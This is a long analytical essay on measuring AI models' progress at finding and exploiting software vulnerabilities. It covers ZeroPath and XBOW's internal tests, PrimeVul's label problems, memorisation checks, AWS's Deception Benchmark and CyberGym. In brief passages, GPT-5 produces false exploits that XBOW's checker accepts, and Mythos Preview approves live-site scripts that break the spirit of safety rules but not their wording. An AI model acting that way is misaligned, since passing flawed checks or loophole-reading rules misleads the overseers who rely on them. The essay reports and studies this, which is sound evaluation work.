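The harness is a more serious problem for the essay's conclusion. ZeroPath had spent months adapting its prompts and tools to the models it had. A new model in a harness built for its predecessor starts at a disadvantage, and the same commenter pointed out that the older model's score is an unnaturally high baseline. Another commenter said METR had found that OpenAI's reasoning models worked best with a substantially different harness.

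A developer of an AI coding agent offered a more specific explanation, that much of the recent gain on SWE-bench came from models getting better at finding the relevant code themselves. By this account, newer models were only somewhat better when someone else chose the code for them. If ZeroPath's scanner selected the code for the model, it would not have benefited from the main improvement.

The practitioner with the execution check partly agreed with Valentine. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had all helped that team a lot, and other models had not. The two accounts agree about OpenAI's reasoning models, but Valentine had found Claude 3.6 and 3.7 underwhelming. The practitioner's team had not yet seriously adapted its prompts to the reasoning models, so it was still debating whether they lacked the ability or the team had failed to bring it out.

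By spring 2025, two security teams had seen no benefit from OpenAI's reasoning models, and at least one of them had done little elicitation. The result was still useful to a company deciding whether to switch models at the time, because it showed that the new model did not help in the product as it stood. It was much weaker evidence about what the models could do.

### "Completely different"

Later in the thread, somebody asked whether the author's experience had changed since Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The reply, apparently from Valentine, began "Completely different" and called the vulnerabilities that "we" were finding with the latest Codex models "crazy". Codex is OpenAI's line of models and tools for programming. A few months earlier, OpenAI's reasoning models had not helped ZeroPath.

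The reply contains no more numbers than the essay did, and neither it nor the company's public record separates the models' contribution from that of ZeroPath's own engineering. ZeroPath dates its post about 170 valid bug reports to curl, a widely used data-transfer program, to October 2025, before Opus 4.5 came out. Those reports covered many ordinary bugs as well as security flaws. In December 2025 it announced seven memory flaws in FFmpeg, which processes video. None of the research posts it listed up to August 2026 has a title indicating that it explains what changed. To settle the matter, ZeroPath would have to run a 2024 model and a 2026 model on the same code, each in a harness adapted to it.

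Others noticed a change around the same time. In March 2026, a commenter wrote that major bug discoveries on Solana, a blockchain platform, had surged within a few weeks, and that several professional auditors attributed this to AI. Willison (2026), a software developer, described the models of November 2025 as an inflection point for programming, because a modest improvement had suddenly made many harder problems solvable.

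According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*, 55% of the models first tested by Forescout, a company that sells cybersecurity products, failed basic vulnerability research, while every model it tested a year later succeeded. However, the first round used chat models and manual prompts, and the second used agents that could run commands. The improvement is therefore the combined result of the models and the harness, and it covers only two benchmark tasks.

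Months of steady benchmark gains can be followed by a sudden practical gain when a task has many steps that must all go right. Suppose finding a certain flaw takes 20 steps, such as locating the right file or noticing that a check is missing, and one wrong step ruins the result. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it finds the flaw in 12% of attempts. At 95% it succeeds in 36% of attempts, and at 99% in 82%. A benchmark that tested single steps would show a rise of 9 points, from 90% to 99%, while the scanner's success rate rose by 70 points. Real steps are not independent, and an agent can sometimes correct its own mistakes, so the true curve would be less steep. If the tasks are long enough, benchmark scores can also rise for months while a scanner gains almost nothing.

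*Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection* (Walker, 2026), published on ZeroPath's own site, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to find defects better than any earlier Anthropic model but still had a high rate of false positives. In July 2026 the company introduced CatastropheBench, a much harder test of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in major software. Every model the company tried scored zero.

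## XBOW, 2025 to 2026: practical gains that public tests missed

XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration tests, had the opposite experience to ZeroPath's. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 with a system card, a document that reports a model's tests and risks. In those tests, GPT-5 did no better on security puzzles than OpenAI's earlier o3, and in places slightly worse. About a week later, *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had improved XBOW's agent more than any previous new model had.

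### Two tests of GPT-5

OpenAI tested whether GPT-5 crossed its threshold for high cyber risk. It gave each model a Linux machine with standard security tools and more than 100 public capture-the-flag puzzles. It ran every puzzle 16 times and scored the results with pass@12, which counts a puzzle as solved if at least one attempt in 12 succeeds. OpenAI also built five simulated networks that a model had to break into from start to finish. Neither GPT-5 nor o3 solved any of them without hints. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 did not cross the threshold, but added that the results were probably lower bounds because a better harness could raise them.

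Pass@12 is a reasonable way to look for dangerous abilities, but it can hide gains in consistency that matter in practice. Suppose a model solves a puzzle in 20% of single attempts. Its chance of at least one success in 12 attempts is 93%. If a new model doubles the single-attempt rate to 40%, the pass@12 score rises only to 99.8%. De Moor and Ziegler wrote that GPT-5 found more elusive flaws and found flaws more consistently. The greater consistency would barely raise OpenAI's score.

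The system card also included an outside test that showed the progress OpenAI's own puzzles had missed. Pattern Labs, a security firm since renamed Irregular, gave GPT-5 its own private challenges. The model solved 17 of 18 easy ones, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It beat o3 overall and solved several challenges that o3 had failed. The firm judged GPT-5 smarter than earlier models but not yet a dependable tool for attackers.

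XBOW's internal test uses open-source applications in which the company's agents once found real flaws. Each application is frozen at its vulnerable version, and an agent then attacks it. XBOW's *Agents Built From Alloys* explains that the agent is given the part of the application to attack and the kind of flaw to look for. It can take up to 80 actions, such as running a terminal command, a Python script or one of XBOW's tools. Beyond 80, XBOW finds it more efficient to start a new agent that does not carry over the old one's false assumptions. The agent gets credit only if it shows the flaw working. The agent had become too good at XBOW's original tasks, so the company had already replaced them with harder ones.

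This is more realistic than a puzzle, because the application and the flaw are real, but it is narrower than an open-ended audit. In XBOW's product, a coordinating program decides where each agent should look, which helps a lot. In Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted ten challenges modelled on real flaws. The agents were generally very good at directed tasks, but became less effective and more expensive when they had to search more widely.

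### What the August numbers show

XBOW's baseline was a mixture of Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, not o3. XBOW calls this mixture an alloy. The harness picked one of the two models at random for each action and kept everything in a single conversation, so each model treated the other's earlier actions as its own. The alloy did better than either model alone and was XBOW's best setup before GPT-5.

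| Measure | Claude and Gemini mixture | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass rate on the internal test | 55% | 79% |
| Share of the other setup's finds that a single run also found | 23% | 70% |
| Median actions needed for an exploit | 24 | 17 |
| Live targets hacked in the same time | Baseline | Nearly twice as many |
| False positives among reported file-reading flaws | 18% | None |

The pass rate is the best controlled of these comparisons, because XBOW kept the same tasks and harness and changed the model. The "doubling" in the title fits the misses, which fell from 45% to 21%, better than the passes, which rose by less than half. The figures don't show how far GPT-5 was ahead of o3, but the gap was probably wider than 24 points, since De Moor and Ziegler wrote that they "didn't get much joy out of o3".

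A team that switched to GPT-5 would probably have lost very little, although GPT-5 missed 30% of the flaws the old setup found. A second run of the old setup would also have missed some of those flaws by chance, and XBOW's earlier data allow a rough estimate of how many. One run of the mixture solved 55% of the internal tasks, and two runs together solved 68.8%. The two runs must therefore have had about 41% of the tasks in common (55 + 55 − 68.8), so a second run repeated about three quarters of the first run's successes. If live sites are similar, GPT-5 found nearly as many of the old setup's flaws as a second run of the old setup would have. The old setup found less than a quarter of the flaws GPT-5 found.

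The drop from 24 actions to 17 is harder to interpret, because an action has no fixed size. GPT-5 often wrote one long script where other models would have sent several short commands, so some of the drop may just reflect larger actions.

The live comparison began with a demonstration at the Black Hat security conference, where XBOW ran its agent against real sites that accept tests through HackerOne, a platform where companies pay for reports of flaws. A week later, XBOW repeated the run with GPT-5, and the agent hacked more sites in the same time. This is the only August result that shows such a gain under real conditions, so it matters most to a buyer. However, each setup had only one short run, and a count of hacked sites does not measure how many flaws the agent found or how serious they were.

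GPT-5 produced almost twice as many findings as before on file-reading flaws, with no false positives. For cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in another user's browser, it occasionally produced a false exploit that XBOW's checking program accepted. A better model can therefore reveal weaknesses in a checking program that an older model never exposed.

De Moor and Ziegler credited much of the difference between OpenAI's results and theirs to XBOW's platform, with its specialised tools, its teams of agents and its coordinator. XBOW sells that platform. In Ziegler (2026), in *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong*, the claim is that the architecture matters as much as the model. It may well, but none of the August figures measures it, because XBOW held the platform constant in all of them. To separate the two effects,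 somebody would have to run o3 and GPT-5 on the same tasks, both with XBOW's harness and with a plain one. (Galea Curmi and Wilde, who varied both the model and the agent software, came closer to this design.)

### Why reasoning models were bad at searching

Like ZeroPath, XBOW had gained little from the early reasoning models. De Moor and Ziegler said that these models made the agent worse. They explained that long thought before acting helps with a logic puzzle because the puzzle contains everything the solver needs. An attacker has to learn about a website by sending requests, looking at the responses and following up anything odd, and can plan very little of this in advance.

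They once watched an agent running DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model from a Chinese developer, reason for many minutes before sending the site any requests. It concluded that a flaw existed, decided where the flaw probably was, and wrote an elaborate exploit script in which every address was wrong.

Later models were more willing to gather information first. Turning on reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4 very slightly, and first made a real difference with xAI's Grok 4. GPT-5 combined exploring with planning by writing a long series of commands that probed the site and, depending on the result, went straight on to the next stage of the attack. De Moor and Ziegler suspected that OpenAI had put more effort into training it to write long, correct scripts.

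This could also explain why scores on OpenAI's puzzles did not improve. The puzzles need little searching, so a model that plans well but explores badly can still score well. If o3 was such a model, GPT-5 could be much better at exploring without scoring much higher on the puzzles. The explanation is plausible, but it rests mostly on observations of agents at work. The closest to an experiment is a comparison of Sonnet 4 with and without reasoning, which found only a small difference.

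XBOW's record also supports part of Valentine's account of 2024 and early 2025. For a while after Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, XBOW found no other developer's model that came close to it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a "modest but recognizable" improvement. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in preview in March 2025, was "a real step up" for XBOW. Valentine published the essay that same month, so the lull may already have been ending.

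### Miss rates in 2026

By April 2026, XBOW was reporting the share of known flaws in its test that each model missed. The rate was 40% for GPT-5, 18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 10% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which XBOW had tried before its release (Ziegler, 2026, *GPT-5.5*).

These figures are not comparable with the 2025 series, so the 2025 mixture's 45% and GPT-5.5's 10% are results on different tests. GPT-5 passed 79% of the tasks in August 2025, a miss rate of 21%, but missed 40% in the 2026 series, presumably because XBOW had made the test harder again. Comparisons within the 2026 series are fair since, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Smaller Bites, Bigger Meals*, XBOW tests every model on the same set of applications. *GPT-5.5 and XBOW* (Ford, 2026), a later advertisement for the product, announced that GPT-5.5 had cut missed flaws by 75% against GPT-5 and by 44% against Opus 4.6,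 which restates the April result (40% to 10%, and 18% to 10%).

XBOW built its private test from real flaws and runs it with and without the application's source code. GPT-5.5 did better without the code than GPT-5 did with it. With the code, GPT-5.5 did so well that Ziegler declared that version of the test "dead", because it had become saturated like many public tests.

Tests that leave more room for improvement can still show progress. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, a test on real systems, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any in the hardest group.

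XBOW built the test from flaws that its own agents had found, so it excludes any that they have always overlooked. A 10% miss rate on the test could therefore understate the share of flaws missed in a customer's application. The flaws also came from open-source software, so models may have seen them in training if the projects published their fixes.

An outside comparison gives some idea of how large the first problem could be. In *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms*, Carettoni and Trummer of the firm Doyensec ran XBOW's scanner and one from its rival Aikido on two open-source applications, and checked every finding by hand. Aikido paid for the work. According to Aikido, its own product found 49 real flaws and XBOW's found 31, with only 3 in common. That makes 77 distinct flaws, so XBOW's recall was at most 40% and Aikido's was at most 64%. Both would be lower if the two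 products missed other flaws, which is likely.

Which product found more flaws also depended on the application. *Hacktron vs. XBOW and Aikido*, which Pedhapati wrote for a third competitor, reports that Doyensec counted 24 real flaws for XBOW and 17 for Aikido in one of the two applications. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 7 for XBOW and 32 for Aikido in the other. XBOW's precision is known only for the first application, where 24 of its 25 reports were correct. That is high, but Ziegler had claimed zero false positives. These results don't show how much either product's performance depended on its model. Aikido also points out that XBOW tested from outside without the source code, which limited what it could find.

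### Mythos Preview: large gains in some tasks

Anthropic gave XBOW early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and ten of the company's experts spent several weeks on the model. Ziegler (2026), in *Mythos for Offensive Security*, reported that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 on the internal test, and 55% fewer when both models had the source code. If the test had not changed since April, the 42% reduction would put Mythos Preview's miss rate at about 10%, level with GPT-5.5's. The 55% figure may depend on a handful of cases, because the models missed so few flaws when they could read the code. In a test of 100 flaws, for example, a fall from 9 misses to 4 would be enough to produce it.

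The other results were mixed. XBOW attacks live sites, so before an agent runs a script, a model has to judge whether the script could damage the site. Ziegler's team labelled 500 borderline scripts by hand. Mythos Preview judged 77.8% of them correctly, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6. The much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 90.1%, but XBOW had tuned the prompts for it, so Opus 4.6 is the fairer comparison. The 3.4-point gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is small enough that it could be due to chance.

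Ziegler also read the model's reasoning and found that Mythos Preview's approvals were often defensible, because the scripts broke the spirit of the rules but not their wording. The model also applied rules too literally when it checked reported flaws. It rejected more false positives than many earlier models, but it also rejected some real flaws when the evidence did not formally meet the stated criteria. Valentine had complained in 2025 that models ignored what the prompt asked for, whereas a scanner built on Mythos Preview could lose findings because the model followed a badly worded prompt too closely.

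XBOW then took away either the source code or access to the live site. All the flaws in this test were visible in the code, but losing the live site still hurt Mythos Preview's performance more than losing the code did, and it hurt other models' performance even more. XBOW sells tests of live sites, so this result helps its business. The scoring also favours live access, because a model must produce a working exploit to get credit, which is much harder if it can't try anything out. For a team that only wants to find and repair flaws in its own code, the 55% is probably the more relevant figure, and the later work on Firefox and curl is more relevant still.

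Outside web applications, Mythos Preview found more real bugs in Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser, than XBOW's earlier setups did, with fewer false positives. It also found real flaws in the sandbox meant to contain attacks that get into V8, Chromium's JavaScript engine. XBOW's earlier attempts on that sandbox had produced many reports but found no real flaws.

Progress within security can be uneven, as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 show. The two models came out in the same month and scored about the same on XBOW's web test. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* covers ExploitBench, in which Carnegie Mellon University researchers asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in V8. With occasional human hints, Mythos Preview gained full control on 21 and GPT-5.5 on 2. But The Decoder also reported that GPT-5.5 was slightly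 ahead on the hardest capture-the-flag tasks of the UK's AI Security Institute.

### Comparing models on equal budgets

In April 2026, XBOW found that whether a test limited an agent's actions or its tokens could reverse the result. When XBOW limited Claude Opus 4.7 to a fixed number of actions, the model found noticeably fewer flaws than earlier models. Ziegler examined the agent's actions and found that Opus 4.6 had written long scripts that tried several things at once, whereas Opus 4.7 took small, precise steps. If one model tries five things in each script and another tries one, a limit of 80 actions allows the first model 400 attempts and the second 80. When XBOW compared Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on the same number of tokens, Opus 4.7 performed better.

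XBOW also tried to change the behaviour by telling the model in the prompt that actions were limited and that ambitious ones were often preferable, but it had no result yet when Ziegler wrote. A team that ran only the action-limited test would have rejected a better model.

Opus 4.7 had already done well on a smaller task. XBOW's agents have to log in to the sites they test, which can require clicking a small button precisely. In 200 such cases, Opus 4.6 clicked correctly 54.5% of the time and Opus 4.7 98.5%. XBOW had avoided using Opus 4.6 to log in because of this weakness, even though the model was very good at finding flaws.

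Mythos Preview's lead also depended on whether budget was measured in actions, tokens or money. It was well ahead of Opus 4.6 by number of actions, but had a smaller lead over GPT-5.5. Ziegler found it far more precise than anything else XBOW had tried when compared by tokens. Anthropic had said it would cost five times as much as an Opus model, and its lead disappeared when models were compared by estimated cost. It was not especially inefficient for a user who wanted high accuracy, but other models gave better value on XBOW's tests.

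The cost comparison works because a cheaper model can run for longer or start again. Suppose a $10 run of a strong model finds 80% of a set of flaws and a $1 run of a weak one finds 50%. If the weak model has a 50% chance of finding each flaw on every run, ten runs will find nearly all of them for the same $10. But if it can't find half the flaws at all, ten runs will still find only 50%.

Real tasks lie somewhere between the two. In XBOW's 2025 data, two runs of the Claude and Gemini mixture would have solved about 80% of the tasks if each task had been equally hard, but they solved 68.8%. The gain from the second run was still more than half of the improvement that GPT-5 brought in a single run. A team that cannot yet get the newest model may therefore gain a good deal by running its current one twice, if it can afford the extra run.

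In July 2026 XBOW applied the same reasoning to cheaper models, mostly without access to source code. XBOW's *The Rise of Affordable Models* places Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 just below Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, performed like a leading closed model from several months earlier. Neither matched Mythos Preview at its best. GLM-5.2 was cheap enough to suit a user with little money and plenty of time. Muse Spark 1.1 did poorly per dollar. XBOW blamed the preview service, which rarely reused stored text, so XBOW paid to process the same text repeatedly. A price comparison can therefore change within weeks even if the model stays the same.

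XBOW's *Mid-Year 2026 AI Model Security Research Report* (2026) added xAI's Grok 4.5 to the models it covered. In CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, Ziegler said that cheaper models given more time could now overtake expensive ones, whereas half a year earlier an open model on a long, complex task "would just get lost" and more time would not have helped.

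## PrimeVul and other collections of vulnerable code

ZeroPath and XBOW kept their tests private, but academic researchers have mostly used public collections of functions, the named blocks of code that make up a program. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers on finding vulnerabilities with machine learning and found that 88% treated the problem as deciding whether a single function is vulnerable. Scores on this task depend heavily on the quality of the collection, and several popular collections were poor.

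### How a fix becomes a label

When developers of an open-source project fix a flaw, they save the changes together as a commit. Researchers collect the commits that public databases link to security flaws. A program then labels the old version of every changed function as vulnerable, and the new version and all unchanged functions as safe. This takes very little human work, so a collection can include hundreds of thousands of functions.

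The method assumes that a security commit changes only vulnerable functions. Suppose a developer adds the missing check to the invoice lookup and, in the same commit, tidies up the function that prints invoices. The program labels the old versions of both functions as vulnerable, although only the lookup was vulnerable.

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares hand checks of the labels in several collections, using some new checks and some from earlier work. Only 25% of the functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul really were, compared with 60% in DiverseVul, the best of the older automatically labelled collections. In Devign, only 24% of the vulnerable labels were right even though people had picked out its security commits, partly because many of those commits did not fix a security flaw. SVEN, whose creators checked the functions by hand,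 reached 94% but has only 803 vulnerable functions.

Duplicate functions inflate scores. Researchers train a model on one part of a collection and test it on another, so a function that appears in both parts tests only the model's memory. In CVEfixes, 18.9% of the test samples had an exact copy in the training part. BigVul also contained identical functions with opposite labels.

*Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft et al., 2023) reported that 20–71% of labels in such datasets are inaccurate and 17–99% of samples are duplicates. Papers in this field often repeat these ranges. Korda and Evron (2026) cite both in *OpenAnt* to explain why they tested their open-source scanner on live projects instead of these datasets. The ranges are wide because the datasets differ, so neither is a good estimate for any particular collection. The 71% comes from labels that an automatic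 tool produced, while Devign had only about 10% duplicates, which is below the published range. Yadav (2025), in *R+R*, later checked samples of the ten most dangerous types of weakness. The labels were wrong for 56% of the samples, and only 31% were both accurate and complete.

### PrimeVul and the fall in scores

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to fix these problems. They merged four older collections, left out Devign, and removed duplicates, including copies that differed only in spacing. They counted a function as vulnerable only if it was the sole function that a security commit changed, or if the official description of the flaw pointed to it. In hand checks, the labels from these two rules were correct 86% and 92% of the time, respectively. PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions. The oldest 80% are for training and the newest 10% for testing, so a model does not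 train on fixes newer than those in its test.

Models scored much lower on PrimeVul than on BigVul. StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 score of 68% on BigVul and 3% on PrimeVul. (F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low.) This comparison exaggerates the effect of bad data, because StarCoder2 had been trained on BigVul but not on PrimeVul. When the researchers trained it on PrimeVul instead, its F1 rose to 18%, still 50 points below its BigVul score. The four other open models they trained this way scored 20% or 21%.

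Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, did not reveal the problem. About 97% of PrimeVul's test functions are safe, so a program that called every function safe would have matched StarCoder2, whose accuracy was 97% with either kind of training. When Ding and colleagues allowed the PrimeVul-trained model to flag at most 0.5% of the safe functions, it missed 90% of the vulnerable ones.

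Wrong labels and duplicates may not fully explain the earlier high scores. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only the number of times each word occurred in a function. It did about as well as leading models on popular datasets, so a high score did not require understanding what the code did.

### Scoring a function together with its repair

PrimeVul also contains pairs of vulnerable functions and their repaired versions, which share at least 80% of their text. Ding and colleagues asked models about each version separately and counted a pair as correct only if the model called the old version vulnerable and the repaired one safe. Tossing a coin for each answer would get 25% of pairs right on average. GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, got only 12.94% right, even when the prompt asked it to reason step by step.

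| Old version | Repaired version | Coin tosses | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerable | Safe (both correct) | 25% | 12.9% |
| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | 25% | 54.3% |
| Safe | Safe | 25% | 24.5% |
| Safe | Vulnerable (both wrong) | 25% | 8.3% |

GPT-4 scored below 25% mainly because it gave the same answer for both versions of the code in about 79% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. It usually failed to tell the two versions apart, as they look almost identical. When it gave different answers, it was right about both versions in 73 pairs and wrong about both in 47, which is somewhat better than chance.

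The 25% is also the highest score that blind guessing can be expected to get. Someone who says "vulnerable" at random 80% of the time would score only 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. Comparing how often a model flags each version is therefore more informative. GPT-4 flagged 67% of the vulnerable functions and 63% of the repaired ones, a gap of about 5 points, compared with an expected gap of zero for any blind guesser.

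### ZeroPath's repeat with Claude Opus 4.6

In April 2026, Walker ran Claude Opus 4.6 on 435 of PrimeVul's pairs for ZeroPath. The model had to list any flaws it found in each function instead of answering yes or no. Walker tried four prompts. One asked for no justification, one for limited evidence and one for a long, structured justification of each flaw. The fourth also made the model consult a checking agent and then revise or drop its findings. Walker ran each prompt three times and reported the medians.

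| Measure | No justification | Limited evidence | Long justification | Long justification and checker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs with findings in the old version and none in the repaired one | 13.6% | 19.3% | 20.1% | 23.2% |
| Recall of the known flaw | 27.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 28.5% |
| Repaired functions with any finding | 52.4% | 36.6% | 37.7% | 43.2% |
| Repaired functions with a finding not made in the old version | 27.4% | 15.6% | 18.6% | 24.7% |

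Asking for even limited evidence reduced findings in repaired functions by 16 points and lowered recall by only 2 points. Some findings in repaired functions may be real, because a function can contain a flaw that the fix did not touch. But Walker thought it implausible that one fix in four had introduced a new flaw, so many findings that appeared only in the repaired version are probably false positives.

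The model also got different pairs right from run to run. With the checker, it got 175 pairs right in at least one of the three runs but only 49 in all three. The total score stayed between 23.1% and 25.3%, so a team that looked only at totals would miss this variation. Together, the three runs found the known flaw in 36.8% of the functions, compared with 28.5% for a typical single run, but a team would also have to triage the false positives from all three.

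The 25% baseline does not apply to Walker's test, because random guessing would not produce a list of specific flaws, so a score of 23.2% is not "worse than chance". Walker called the comparison with GPT-4 very rough, since the two models did different tasks. The gap in flagging rates is probably easier to compare. It was between 11 and 17 points for Opus 4.6, depending on the prompt, and 5 points for GPT-4.

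Walker set the model's reasoning effort to medium and showed it each function without the rest of the program, which probably kept its scores low. Risse and colleagues found that, like the invoice function, more than 90% of functions in popular datasets are impossible to judge without such context. Ding and colleagues made the same objection to their own benchmark. An agent that can look up the surrounding code has an easier task, so a poor score on isolated functions is fairly weak evidence of how it would do on a whole project.

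Opus 4.6 also judged which of its own findings matched the known flaw. This is a smaller concern because the model was given the CVE record and the fix. It agreed with a human expert in 51 of 52 cases, although a sample that small cannot rule out a 10% error rate. Walker's conclusion that a model needs a larger system around it is in ZeroPath's commercial interest, but the company published its code and data.

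Newer models still have trouble telling the vulnerable version of a program from the fixed one. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 64 pairs from SVEN, all involving programs that use memory after releasing it. GPT-5.6 Sol called both versions vulnerable in 33% of pairs, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 42%. About 60% of the models' correct verdicts came with made-up or uncheckable claims, which a yes-or-no score does not measure. In one case, Sonnet 5 called both versions of a function vulnerable and cited an old CVE number as support.

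### When a model may already know the flaw

A model that cites a CVE number may be remembering a flaw rather than finding it. It is not clear how much having test data in a model's training raises its scores. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) added 20% of the test data to a model's training, and its F1 score rose by 0.08 to 0.11. They found no PrimeVul content in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but developers also use other sources, so models may still have seen it. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) reports no measurable advantage on flaws whose CVE numbers also appeared in the training data. But a fix can involve several functions, and the model had often trained on a different function from the one it was tested on.

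Newer tests guard against memorisation in several ways. *JavaVulBench* (2026) separates flaws published before a model's training data ended from those published afterwards. This shows which flaws a model could have memorised but not which it did, and the supply of unseen flaws shrinks with every new model. *RealVuln* (2026) adds 120 traps, which are pieces of safe code in the same projects as the real flaws. Remembering that a file contains a flaw does not help a model recognise the safe code beside it. Other testers use unpublished flaws.

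Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, hid the identity of the software instead. They collected 132 flaws disclosed between January 2025 and March 2026. Like the invoice flaw, all of them broke an application's own rules. One was in Graylog, a program for managing logs, where an ordinary user could create an access token with an administrator's powers. The researchers renamed Graylog "operations-console", changed the address of the faulty function and disguised 13 other details. They also checked that the original attack still worked on the disguised version and failed on the patched one.

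Six agents each attempted every flaw twice, once with the source code and once without, with a limit of 20 minutes and $5 per attempt. A hidden monitor recorded whether the agent had achieved the forbidden effect. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, succeeding in 23.11% of its attempts. All six agents failed on 69 of the 132 flaws. The researchers then took ten of these unsolved flaws, added two stronger models and allowed an hour and $50 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra refused to take part, and only 8 of the 139 attempts that went ahead succeeded. In the main test, agents most often failed because they did not work out who should be forbidden to do what. Valentine had called this kind of inference hard in 2025.

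Yang and colleagues measured the effect of recognition by restoring the product names and versions for 20 of the flaws, which raised the success rate from 21.25% to 40.83%. On Copyparty, a file server, it rose from 2 of 12 attempts to all 12. Names could also mislead a model: Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, spent its run on Gitea, a code-hosting program, looking for old Gitea flaws and missed the real one. In total, 64 attempts changed from failure to success and 17 changed from success to failure. Each attempt was a single run, so some of these changes are luck, but the net gain is probably too large for luck alone.

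However, not all of that gain comes from memorised flaws. A product's name can also help a model recall how the application normally works, and only 24% of the attempts with names drew on knowledge of past or likely vulnerabilities. A team auditing a well-known open-source program can reasonably take advantage of this gain. It isn't available for software that a company wrote for its own use, so the anonymised result is the better guide there. Both results count only the target flaw, so they don't measure the chance of finding any useful flaw. GPT-5.4 got no credit for four other genuine defects it reported in Gitea.

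### Code that looks risky but is safe

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, released the Deception Benchmark in September 2026 to measure how well models recognise safe code. Amazon also develops models, and the test included one of them. AWS's *The state of AI for security* gives the example of a web page that uses a visitor's input in a database query. The page looks open to attack, but the program passes the input separately from the command, so the visitor cannot change what the query does. Valentine complained in 2025 that models called harmless database code dangerous. In other samples, the code stays the same and only its surroundings differ, such as a network rule that blocks the attack.

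The benchmark has 14,822 samples in 16 programming languages. Of these, 9,695 count towards the score, and about half of those are vulnerable. The unscored samples are there to make it harder to optimise for the test, and AWS keeps all the labels private. Several reviewers checked each label independently, and AWS stopped scoring any sample they disagreed on. A human review of 100 scored samples found no errors, a far better result than for the older collections.

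AWS gave 12 models a single pass at each sample, without tools. It used two prompts, one direct and one that asked for proof of an exploit. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Safe code flagged, direct | Flaws missed, direct | Safe code flagged, proof | Flaws missed, proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.8% | 1.3% | 63.6% | 12.4% |
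| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.7% | 0.2% | 32.5% | 16.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |

Most models labelled nearly everything vulnerable when given the direct prompt. Asking for proof reduced the false positives but made most models miss many more real flaws. None of the 12 models kept both its false positive and false negative rates below 10%, which AWS considers the minimum standard for production use.

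Newer models were not reliably better. Opus 5 was a large improvement on Opus 4.8 with the direct prompt, but GPT-5.4 was more accurate than both of its successors with either prompt. A team that switched from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol because of Sol's general scores could have got many more false positives. The comparison may not be entirely fair, though, because AWS built the benchmark by discarding samples that leading models easily got right. If AWS used any of the tested models to do this, their scores would be lower as a result. The selection also makes the test harder than ordinary code, so a team should not expect a model to flag 40% or 90% of the safe functions in the team's own code.

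AWS doubts that a harness would solve the problem, because asking a model the same question again does not give it knowledge it lacks. AWS did not test this, and a harness can also let the model read the network settings, for example, or try the attack. But a failed attack does not prove that code is safe, so a harness that keeps only proven findings will throw out some real flaws.

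## CyberGym and the tests that replaced it

Wrong labels were a serious weakness of the older function collections. CyberGym, a benchmark that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released in 2025, uses crashes to judge answers instead. An agent gets a whole project and a description of a known flaw, and has to produce an input that makes the program crash. The developers of the Claude, Kimi and GLM models all adopted the test for their system cards. Within about a year, the leading models' scores were so close that the test could hardly distinguish them.

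### How CyberGym works

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs by feeding them huge numbers of random inputs. The median project has about 387,000 lines of code. An AI agent receives the code from before the fix, a working copy of the program and a description of the flaw, usually about 24 words long. It can submit an input, see what the program does and try again.

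The grader runs the input on two versions of the program, one from before the fix and one from after. Both versions contain sanitizers, which are extra checks that stop a program when it misuses memory. The agent succeeds if the old version crashes and the patched version does not. The second condition helps exclude crashes caused by other flaws that a large program may contain, since those crashes would usually still happen after the fix.

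Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.9% of the tasks without extended reasoning, more than any other model in that setting. On a sample of 300 tasks, GPT-5 rose from 7.7% with minimal reasoning to 22.0% with high reasoning. Three models that other developers had trained specially for SWE-bench scored 2% or less, so their skill at repairing Python projects did not carry over. (They had only 32 billion parameters each, which may explain part of the gap.)

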